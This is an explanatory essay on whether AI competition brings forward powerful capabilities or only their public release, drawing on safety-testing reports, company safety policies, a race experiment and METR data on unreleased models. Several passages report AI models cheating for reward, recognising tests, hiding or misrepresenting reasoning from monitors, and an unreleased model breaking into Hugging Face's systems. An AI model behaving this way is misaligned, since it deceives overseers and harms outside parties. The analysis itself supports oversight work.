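# Does competition bring powerful AI forward, or only its release?

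## What are the two claims, and which dates are they about?

The "AI race" is the rivalry among companies, and among states, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best-known companies in it, and the United States and China are the leading states. People often say that "the race is speeding up AI", and they may mean either of two things.

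People who say that competition speeds up AI may be making either of two claims. The release claim is that competition gets AI systems to the public sooner, for instance because a company afraid of losing customers shortens its safety tests. The capability claim is that competition brings forward the date on which a system with some powerful ability first exists in any laboratory, even if nobody outside that laboratory can use it or knows about it. The supposed cause in both claims is competitive pressure, the incentive to move faster because a rival firm or state may get there first. The supposed effects are different events that can happen many months apart, so a person can accept either claim and reject the other without contradiction.

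### The life of a frontier model

To build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, a developer first buys or rents compute, which includes specialized chips and the data centers and electricity to run them. The first and largest training stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from very large amounts of data. A language model does this by predicting the next word in text. Later training makes the model useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward, for example by producing a correct answer or getting a human rater's approval.

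The model acquires its abilities somewhere in these training stages. The capability date is the date when a system with a given ability first exists anywhere, released or not. Each ability has its own date, because one model can gain different abilities at different times. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, but according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model finished training in August 2022, and outside testers then examined early versions. The launched version could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems than those early versions. The capability date for most of what GPT-4 could do was therefore August 2022 or earlier, but for some tasks it may have been months later.

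Once a model works, the developer's own staff can start using it, including for AI research. This internal use may come before a public release or without one. Safety tests follow or run alongside it. The developer may then give limited access to selected customers, and later open the model to everyone. The release date is when people outside the developer can first use a system with the ability in question, so limited access for customers counts as release. Access for outside experts who probe the model on the developer's behalf is part of safety testing and doesn't count. The time from the capability date to the release date is the release lag. For GPT-4 it was about seven months, six of which OpenAI spent on safety research, risk assessment and revisions.

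A third date is when a model becomes widely adopted, which is often much later than the other two. Even if anyone can use a model on the day it is released, a hospital or a bank may need years to build its work around it. Competition could also affect adoption, but neither claim is about that.

Real projects do not pass through these stages in strict order. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work on its own for long periods and had given to a limited number of staff. Internal use exposed failures that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Safety checks have also moved into training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety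 documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold. Skipping a test that would have been run after training brings only the release forward, but skipping one that would have interrupted training may bring forward the capability itself.

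### How the dates add up

The three quantities are tied together by definition:

release date = capability date + release lag

The same holds for changes. If competition moves the release date, the size of the move is the sum of its effects on the other two terms:

change in release date = change in capability date + change in release lag

Two invented cases show what that sum can leave unclear. Suppose that without competition, an ability would first exist in March 2028 and the developer would hold the model back for six months. The developer would then release it in September 2028.

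| | Capability date | Release lag | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without competition | March 2028 | 6 months | September 2028 |
| Competition shortens only the lag | March 2028 | 1 month | April 2028 |
| Competition brings capability forward and lengthens the lag | September 2027 | 12 months | September 2028 |

With the shorter lag, the public gets the model five months sooner, but no laboratory has the ability any earlier, so only the release claim is true. In the bottom row, competition brings the ability forward by six months but also adds six months to the wait before release. The release date stays the same, so only the capability claim is true. The developer's staff have sole access for a year to a system that would otherwise not have existed until March.

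Capability arrives earlier only in the bottom row, but launch dates alone would show five months of acceleration in the middle row and none in the bottom one. The change in a launch date is the sum of the change in the capability date and the change in the lag before release. Different pairs of changes can give the same sum, so estimating the effect on capability requires separate evidence about the lag.

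Both dates mark the first time something happens anywhere in the world, so they may come from different developers. Suppose one laboratory reaches an ability in March and keeps the model to itself, while a second reaches it in July and releases its model in August. The release lag is five months, even though the second laboratory waited only one month and the first has released nothing. Without the second laboratory, the lag would last until the first chose to release. A rival can therefore shorten the lag without any developer cutting any tests.

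### What "transformative" refers to

The capability claim matters most for very large abilities. Forecasters usually call AI with such abilities "transformative", but the word can refer to either an ability or an effect on the world, and the two meanings give different dates.

The usual source is Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky gave two definitions. The short one is about effects: AI counts as transformative if it sets off a transition at least as big as the ones that farming and, later, industry brought about. The longer one is mostly about what systems are capable of, and a system needs to meet only one of its three conditions:

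- It could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself a technology, such as AI surveillance or autonomous weapons, advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

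Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. A system that could do most paid work and stayed on a company's servers would satisfy the longer definition on the day it first ran, but it would not satisfy the short one until it had triggered a change in the outside world. The longer definition's science and technology conditions also depend on what the world later does with the results, so its condition about jobs and wages is the cleanest test of capability alone.

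Later writers tended to define powerful AI by its effects. LessWrong's *Transformative AI*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum where much of this discussion takes place, distinguishes the term from "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" because those refer to capabilities, while "transformative" refers to consequences. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared several definitions and found it far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to precipitate change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

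Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, added another possible date, the point at which developments in AI have more or less "locked in" a transformative impact. Open Philanthropy had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 percent or more. Muehlhauser explained in a footnote that the impact only had to be locked in by then and could happen later, much as the industrial revolution's eventual effects may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of them still lay ahead.

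Two forecasters who both write "2036" may therefore be predicting events a decade apart. The capability claim requires the ability reading, in which the date is when a system that could do the work first exists, regardless of who, if anyone, uses it.

### Sooner than what?

The release claim compares the actual release date with what it would have been without competition, and the capability claim makes the same comparison for the capability date. Both claims therefore depend on a counterfactual, a world without competition that nobody can observe. Fast progress does not establish either claim, because AI might have improved just as quickly with less competition, for example if chips were getting cheaper anyway.

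"Without competition" also needs a definition. It might mean a single laboratory with all the talent and money, a leader whose followers are years behind, or several laboratories bound by a treaty. An undated question on LessWrong, *Is there an analysis of the common consideration that splitting an AI lab into two …*, makes a definite comparison between one laboratory and the two it might split into, as happened when former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Its author lists two separate consequences that people expect from a split. The new rivals would rush toward transformative AI, and they would neglect safety work relative to capabilities.

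The author then gives reasons to doubt that a split speeds anything up. Dividing a team may lower its total output, as the extreme case of everyone working alone suggests. A competitive mindset may favor straightforward engineering over the chance discovery of new methods, and how much that matters depends on whether transformative AI needs a breakthrough or only larger models. Rivals may also stop publishing sooner, which slows everyone else. Finally, the author considers that a competing laboratory may have been inevitable. In that case, the split should be compared with another rival appearing later, which makes its effect on the capability date smaller. Whether a split brings that date forward or pushes it back is therefore an empirical question, and the answer can change with the baseline.

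### Why people run the claims together

Most people learn that an AI ability exists when someone releases it, so they can't tell the capability date from the release date. When several launches come close together, they can't tell whether labs are developing abilities faster or just waiting less time to release them.

The vocabulary makes the two dates harder to tell apart. "Ship" nearly always means release, but "develop" may or may not include release, and "deploy" has come to cover internal use as well as release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, "internal deployment" and "external deployment". A report that a company has "deployed" a model could mean that its engineers have it or that the public does. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that competition gives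 companies an incentive "to develop faster", and they treated being first "to develop and deploy" a system as a single prize. Their account of responsible development includes a willingness to delay a release. That usage suits their subject, whether companies will invest enough in safety, but it leaves open whether the faster development they feared would change when a system first exists or only when customers get it.

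The GPT-4 report contains a plainer case of merging. OpenAI listed a decline in safety standards, the spread of bad norms and "accelerated AI timelines" as dangers of racing, and called them all "acceleration risk". The company then recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how changes to the launch would affect indicators of that risk. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months would reduce it, and so would quieter publicity. But because the term covers all three dangers, we can't tell from these predictions whether the forecasters expected rivals to keep better safety standards, to reach new capabilities later, or both.

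*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) still treats capability, release and adoption as one process. Its section on race dynamics moves from pressure to put development speed ahead of safety testing, to a company that tests less in order to "accelerate deployment", to the faster embedding of AI in critical infrastructure. These passages concern, in turn, something close to the capability date, the release date and the adoption date.

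*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), published in December 2022, clearly separated the two claims. Grace urged people worried about catastrophe to consider slowing AI on purpose. She defined slowing to include a general fall in the speed of progress, a shift of effort away from riskier kinds of work, and a halt to some categories of work until developers could show that the work was safe. These are all changes to what laboratories build. Among the duller ways to slow AI, Grace also mentioned lobbying for shared norms on when to pause the deployment of models, which on its face concerns release.

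Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at OpenAI and one of Askell's co-authors in 2019, commented under peterhartree's forum post *Katja Grace* (2022), which linked to the essay. He objected that reducing investment in compute and showing more restraint on deployment were very different things, and that not all such measures amounted to slowing AI. He proposed keeping that phrase for reducing the rate at which the world's peak or average AI capabilities improve, "regardless of whether or how they are deployed or not". The capability claim is that competition raises this rate.

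Another commenter, Seo Sanghyeon, suggested that restraint on deployment should reduce funding, which should slow the improvement of peak capability. A longer release lag for today's model would then push back the capability date of a later one. Brundage thought this link was weak. Cheaper compute had been an important driver of progress, and historically it had come mostly from sources such as general improvement in semiconductors and spending on video games, rather than from deployment of the most powerful systems. DeepMind had justified its cost to Google through narrower products like speech synthesis, and by some accounts Google regarded it as a long-term investment that did not need immediate revenue. Brundage added several times that this could change, and said the signs would be data centers taking a larger share of the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue and more companies deploying powerful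 language models.

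## Does competition shorten safety testing and bring releases forward?

Competition can most directly bring a release forward by cutting the time a developer spends testing a finished model. Journalists have gathered a fair amount of evidence that tests got shorter, mostly from people close to the work. There is less evidence about the reason, because few people outside a company know why it chose a particular launch date.

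### From six months to a few days

Most of the detailed accounts concern OpenAI, and they usually take the six months of safety work on GPT-4 as the baseline. According to an anonymous source in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into that period. They would have missed these in a one-week test unless they had worked much faster.

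Testers had one week to evaluate GPT-4o in the spring of 2024. The model was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for checking whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, for instance by teaching people to build biological weapons. Three anonymous people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, in a July 2024 report reprinted by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

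A representative of the OpenAI team that ran the tests, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that they took one week. He called this sufficient but "squeezed". Lindsey Held, a company spokesperson, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

The representative said he had agreed with the company's leaders in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. A bad result would therefore have changed which version the public got, but the launch could still have gone ahead on the same day. The episode is good evidence that a launch date limited the testing. It is weaker evidence about competition, because a company without competitors can also set a date and refuse to move it. The people the Post quoted blamed the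 company's leaders and its attachment to "shiny products", and none of them named a rival.

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate its latest models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, not necessarily all of them testers (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). OpenAI used to allow months, according to Chivers's summary, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The model about to launch was o3, which was built to reason at length before answering. The sources said that OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

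A person who knew o3's development and testing gave a somewhat different reason, which Windows Central quoted: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." Demand can hurry a release even without rivalry, since a monopolist with impatient customers also earns money sooner by launching sooner. Rivalry adds the risk that those customers will go elsewhere while they wait, but the sources did not say how much that risk contributed to the hurry.

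The Financial Times also reported a gap in testing that does not depend on whether anyone felt rushed. OpenAI had committed to checking for misuse by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on selected data, to see how much dangerous help they could give. It had done this only with older, less capable models. The Decoder noted that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for any newer model.

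Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair". That same week, OpenAI released another model, GPT-4.1, without publishing a safety report.

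A model can reach the public months after it is developed even if its final safety tests take only days. OpenAI announced benchmark results for an early version of o3 in December 2024 and released the model in April 2025, so much of what o3 could do had existed for about four months before the public could use it. Longer final tests would have added to that delay, but the reported drop in testing time from "months" to "days" greatly overstates how much sooner the public got the model.

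### Outside testers in 2026

By July 2026, people who test models for several companies were making similar complaints. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said they were getting far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and a usage cap kept them from running large evaluations before the launch. These limits may greatly reduce how much testing they can do in the time they have.

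Testing also required more work than before. Harder tests use more compute, and some need expensive material. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a cybersecurity test, using serious unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Models had also begun to cheat more and to recognize when they were being tested, so testers needed more effort to reach the same confidence. Even if testers had been given as much time as before, their results would have provided less assurance.

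Axios did not say how many testers complained or which developers had cut testers' time, and it printed no developer's reply on that point. It described the companies as racing to get models to market. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organization METR, instead emphasized testers' dependence on the companies. He said companies give testers access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side", and he saw the short windows and limited access as results of that dependence.

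If Chan is right, the length of a test depends on who has the power to insist on more time, as well as on how close the nearest rival is. A law that guaranteed testers a month of full access would then lengthen the tests even if the companies competed as hard as before. Competition may well still be the reason companies volunteer so little time.

### Would tests have become shorter anyway?

Developers have offered several reasons for shorter tests other than caring less about safety, including automation. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the Financial Times story, describes a growing set of automated tests designed to keep up with faster releases. The *Preparedness Framework* itself requires these tests for every model it covers. Slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to provoke dangerous behavior, follows if the company's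 Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence.

Software can plausibly finish in a day what once took a team weeks, so part of the fall in testing time may not have reduced safety. But automation does not explain everything the Financial Times reported. Its sources complained of less thorough tests and too few resources, and the company did not run fine-tuning checks on its newer models.

Developers also release improvements more often. OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models "more frequently and sometimes without major new training runs". A small update may need less testing than a new model. For example, one hypothetical developer might test one big model a year for six months, while another tests twelve small updates a year for two weeks each. Both would spend about the same total time on testing, but someone who compared only the days before each launch would conclude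 that the second developer tests more than 90 percent less.

This argument works better for minor updates than for o3. The Preparedness Framework requires tests for incremental updates only when they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, but it lists o3 as an example of a frontier model that needs them. Competition might also be the reason a company releases more often, in which case frequent updates are one way competition brings releases forward.

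Finally, testers can start before the final version exists. A former technical employee told the Financial Times that testing these earlier versions, called checkpoints, was bad practice because developers keep changing the model afterward. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it launched. How much this matters depends on what developers change late in the process. GPT-4 improved after outside experts had examined its early versions, so finding no problems in a checkpoint would not always mean the final model had none.

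The GPT-4 comparison has the same problem in reverse. Its six months included work on those early versions, whereas the "days" for later models may describe only the last stage. Some testing has since moved even earlier. In its November 2026 outline of how it manages risk, OpenAI placed alignment tests at the stage when only its own staff use the model. These tests check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organization Apollo Research, argued in the Axios article that external release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad goals could already do harm during training or internal tests. As more testing happens at those stages, the time spent testing just before launch becomes a poorer measure of how carefully a company tests.

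Together these changes probably account for a good part of the fall from months to days. A developer without close rivals might also have launched sooner, to earn revenue or get feedback from users, or it might have kept the old schedule and used the time saved for harder tests. Whether competition shortened testing depends on which it would have done, and the testing episodes do not show that.

### When a company says it moved a launch

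At least one public statement offers more direct evidence that a rival prompted earlier releases. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1 on X, said it was invigorating to have a new competitor, and announced that "we will pull up some releases."

Altman named a rival as the reason for releasing products earlier, but he did not say which products or how much earlier. OpenAI's next model, o3-mini, launched on January 31. That launch seems to have kept its original schedule, because Altman had said two weeks earlier, before R1 came out, that o3-mini would ship in about a couple of weeks. Measuring DeepSeek's effect would require comparing OpenAI's planned dates for its other releases before and after R1 appeared, and companies rarely publish those dates.

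By September 2026 Altman was saying that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside to address the risks of AI. He also hinted at a coordinated plan in the same interview, published as *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026). He is in a position to know what pressure his company is under, but he could also gain from an agreement that restrained his rivals. His remarks are therefore better evidence that the pressure exists than of how large it is.

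### Safety rules that depend on what rivals do

Companies have also set out in their safety policies the conditions under which a rival's behavior could reduce the safety work they require of themselves. These policies do not show that any particular launch came early.

OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, under the heading "Marginal risk". It applies when another developer develops or releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. The reasoning is that such a system already makes the world more dangerous, and OpenAI's own precautions can then reduce the risk by less.

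Under the clause, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim, which the clause says is "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". This limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards in response to a single rival. If two companies both followed the rule, neither could use the other's lower standards as a reason to go below them. But both could still lower their safeguards to just above those of a third company that had no such rule.

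The framework also takes rivals into account in its ordinary review. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about other companies' safeguards. Only the clause on marginal risk requires the company to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, so outsiders would find it harder to notice if a rival's conduct had influenced a decision in the ordinary review.

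OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it "remains the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). By then, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still judged Astra by the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement that contains the clause.

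The August announcement also illustrates that competition is only one of the forces on a company. OpenAI had strong rivals at the time, but it still made new monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, even though this required roughly 20 percent more compute. Constantin traced the decision to the two security problems.

Anthropic's change went further, because it dropped a promise to stop when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors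 are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement that cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, describes a collective action problem, in which each party would prefer that everyone be careful but loses out by being careful alone. It argued that if one developer paused and the rest did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that had paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and wrote that it could not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

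An appendix already in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) sets out what the company will do in particular competitive situations. The strongest commitments concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose research contribution would double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic has committed to |
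|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
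| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close race against careless competitors, so Anthropic does not promise to delay when competitive pressure is greatest. It partly addressed this in April 2026 by adding that it might pause in other cases too, and under the July text it would "strongly consider" doing so. But the company would still make that decision at the time, whereas the old policy was meant to settle it in advance.

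This is the best documentary evidence that a developer changed its safety commitments partly because of competition. It is weaker evidence about launch dates. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, "has not yet arisen", so the company was preparing for a future choice. It also had reasons unrelated to rivals, including that specific lists of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid". The old promise covered training as well as release, so dropping it could also affect when a capability first exists.

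### A simulated race

An experiment can in principle do what these episodes cannot, which is to vary one thing and hold the rest fixed. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, put them in pairs, and had each play a company developing a technology. In every round both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did:

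| Your choice | Payoff if the rival chooses Safe | Payoff if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever had made more progress won a prize of 100, and tied players split it. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

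In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 each. If one switches to Unsafe throughout, that player wins and gets 121.6, while the other gets only 5.4. When the maximum risk is 10 percent, switching is very attractive, with an average payoff of about 109. At 60 percent, the average payoff falls to about 49, less than the safe tie. Even then, a cautious player has reason to worry that the other will switch, since that would cut the cautious player's payoff from 59 to 5.4.

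The results supported none of the main hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90 percent as with 60 percent. Their appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing that people did not behave as the original model predicted.

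The findings in the paper's title and summary come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not planned in advance, of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The strongest pattern was imitation. In the simpler regressions, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if a rival had chosen it in the previous round. In the regression that the researchers had planned, which allows for each pair's general tendency, the estimated effect was much smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

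The evidence that falling behind leads people to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe rose by about a third for each step they were behind. That estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left each participant's first-round choice out of the regression. Among participants who had themselves just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again than those who were behind.

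The rules of the game also suggest an explanation other than fear. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could choose Unsafe and collect the higher payoff at no risk. A real laboratory in second place would still suffer if its model caused a disaster.

There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the results to firms. The participants were individuals playing a short game for small stakes, and 44 percent of them were South African. AI companies have boards, regulators and reputations, and they face several rivals whose progress they can only partly see. Their accidents may also harm people outside the race, whereas a setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk.

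The researchers never varied competition itself. Every participant had a rival and a prize to win, so there was no comparison group of people developing the technology alone. The experiment can show how people behave at different points in a race, but not how much more safely they would have acted without one. It also cannot separate the claim that competition brings release forward from the claim that it brings capability forward, because an Unsafe choice sped up development and players made no later decision about when to launch.

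## Does competition always shorten the wait between training and release?

Developers decide when to launch a model, and they can use it themselves for months before they sell it. Competition gives them reasons to launch early, but it can also give them reasons to wait, for instance if the work of launching would delay the next model. In 2026 some of the most capable models stayed out of general use for months while their developers competed hard. Strong competition can therefore coexist with a long release lag, although that alone doesn't show that competition caused the lag.

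### Models that waited in 2026

Anthropic's staff began using the first version of a model called Claude Mythos on February 24, 2026, according to the blog post *Beware delaying public deployment*. The public still didn't have Mythos when the post appeared about four months later. The post describes the delay as voluntary and gives it as an example of a developer waiting until a model passes safety tests.

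Anthropic had meanwhile given Mythos to a limited number of outside partners through a program called Project Glasswing. If that access counts as release, as access for selected customers does, then the release lag ended when the partners got the model, and the four months were only the wait for everyone else. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, distinguished the early internal checkpoint that staff had started with from the much stronger April version that went to Glasswing participants. Anything that only the April version could do has a later capability date than February 24, so its release lag was shorter.

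The restriction kept most users from a model with a large lead. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on a score that combines tests of hacking ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

The US government caused the next delays. It placed export controls, which normally restrict what a company may supply to foreigners, on another Anthropic model, Claude Fable. By late June it had also restricted public deployment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that the controls on Fable may also have delayed use by Anthropic's own staff, though they didn't delay the model's development.

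The government's decisions are little evidence of what competition does, because OpenAI and Anthropic may have been as eager to launch as ever. Mythos is better evidence, because Anthropic kept it from most customers for at least four months even though the model was well ahead in a valuable skill and they would presumably have paid for it. Competition was too weak to force a general release in that time, but there is no sign in this case that it lengthened the wait.

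Later in the year, the public learned what some unreleased models could do by seeing their results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had resisted proof for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems, according to the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026). Even after a proof is published, only the developer can set the unreleased model to work on another problem. The Riemann proof therefore gives a latest possible capability date for an ability that has no release date yet.

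### What insiders told Axios

More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Mills for the article, which Axios published on November 24. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Researchers hadn't found technical ways to control the most advanced models, which had become better at cheating to earn rewards in training. Some of these models hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or misrepresented it. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release such models safely.

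People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. Some wanted to stop training new ones. Halting training would delay new capabilities, while keeping models internal would only lengthen the wait between training and release, perhaps indefinitely.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility started in training and covered its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and had already delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow more security work. Neither spokesperson addressed how far ahead the internal models were.

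The number of sources makes a considerable gap credible, but they were anonymous, and the article gives no scores or dates for the models they described. The sources also said the models were withheld for safety reasons. The article presents competition for money as a pressure to release, since employees who knew what a release would involve feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

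### How large is the gap?

The best public measurements come from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic showed the evaluation organization METR data on its unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Competition therefore limits what outsiders can learn about the wait between training and release, whether or not it shortens that wait.

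METR published scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many standard tests into one number. An unreleased model that METR called Model 4, which finished training in September or October, scored 178.6. The public models Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 174.5 and 172.5, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report on the assessment. Anthropic's staff therefore had a model that scored 4.1 points higher than the better of those two public models.

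Comparing one pair of models measures the gap at only one moment. In a November 2026 LessWrong post, *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used METR's chart to compare internal and public capabilities day by day, from the arrival of the early Mythos Preview in late February to that of Model 4 in late September. The average gap was about 5 points. Accounting for a rollback of Anthropic's Fable, which cut off public access for a period and would not show up in release dates, brings the average to 5.4 points.

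A point on the index has no everyday meaning, but dividing the gap by the rate of progress turns it into time:

gap in months = gap in points ÷ points gained per month

Scores on the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterward, according to 新智元. At the newer rate, models gain about 2.4 points a month, so Brinton's 5 points correspond to roughly two months of progress. At the older rate they would have corresponded to four. The same formula also works in reverse, to show how far behind the public is after a given wait:

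| Wait before release | Gap at 15 points a year | Gap at 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 points | 2.4 points |
| 2 months | 2.5 points | 4.8 points |
| 4 months | 5.0 points | 9.7 points |
| 6 months | 7.5 points | 14.5 points |

Suppose a company always releases its models two months after its staff get them. If progress speeds up from 15 to 29 points a year, the staff's lead over the public nearly doubles, because models improve more in those two months. A growing gap in points therefore doesn't by itself show that companies are holding models back for longer.

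The conversion is only as accurate as the rate it uses. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, pointed out that METR's estimate of how much progress has sped up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. Applying that range to the older rate of 15 points a year puts Brinton's average between about six weeks and three and a half months.

Two months is how long models take to gain 5 points at the average rate, so it can be shorter than the wait for a particular model, such as the four months or more that the public waited for Mythos. During that wait, a company can release other improved models, which narrow the gap even though the best model stays restricted.

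The average also depends on which models it includes. It starts on the day an unusually strong internal model arrived, so it is probably larger than an average over a longer period would be. Two other internal models in METR's chart were only 1.6 to 1.7 points better than public models with the same dates. That is about three weeks of progress, according to a LessWrong comment in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). Brinton also compared Anthropic's internal models only with Anthropic's own public models. If OpenAI had a better public model on some of those days, the best public model was less far behind than the average suggests.

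Other features of the data make the gap look smaller than it was. METR's chart dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, but a small group may have had it earlier, and its abilities first appeared during training. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy to separate the best models. Model 4 scored above 50 percent on all 15 benchmarks it took, and its overall score rose to 179.7 when METR left out three with faulty or extremely hard questions.

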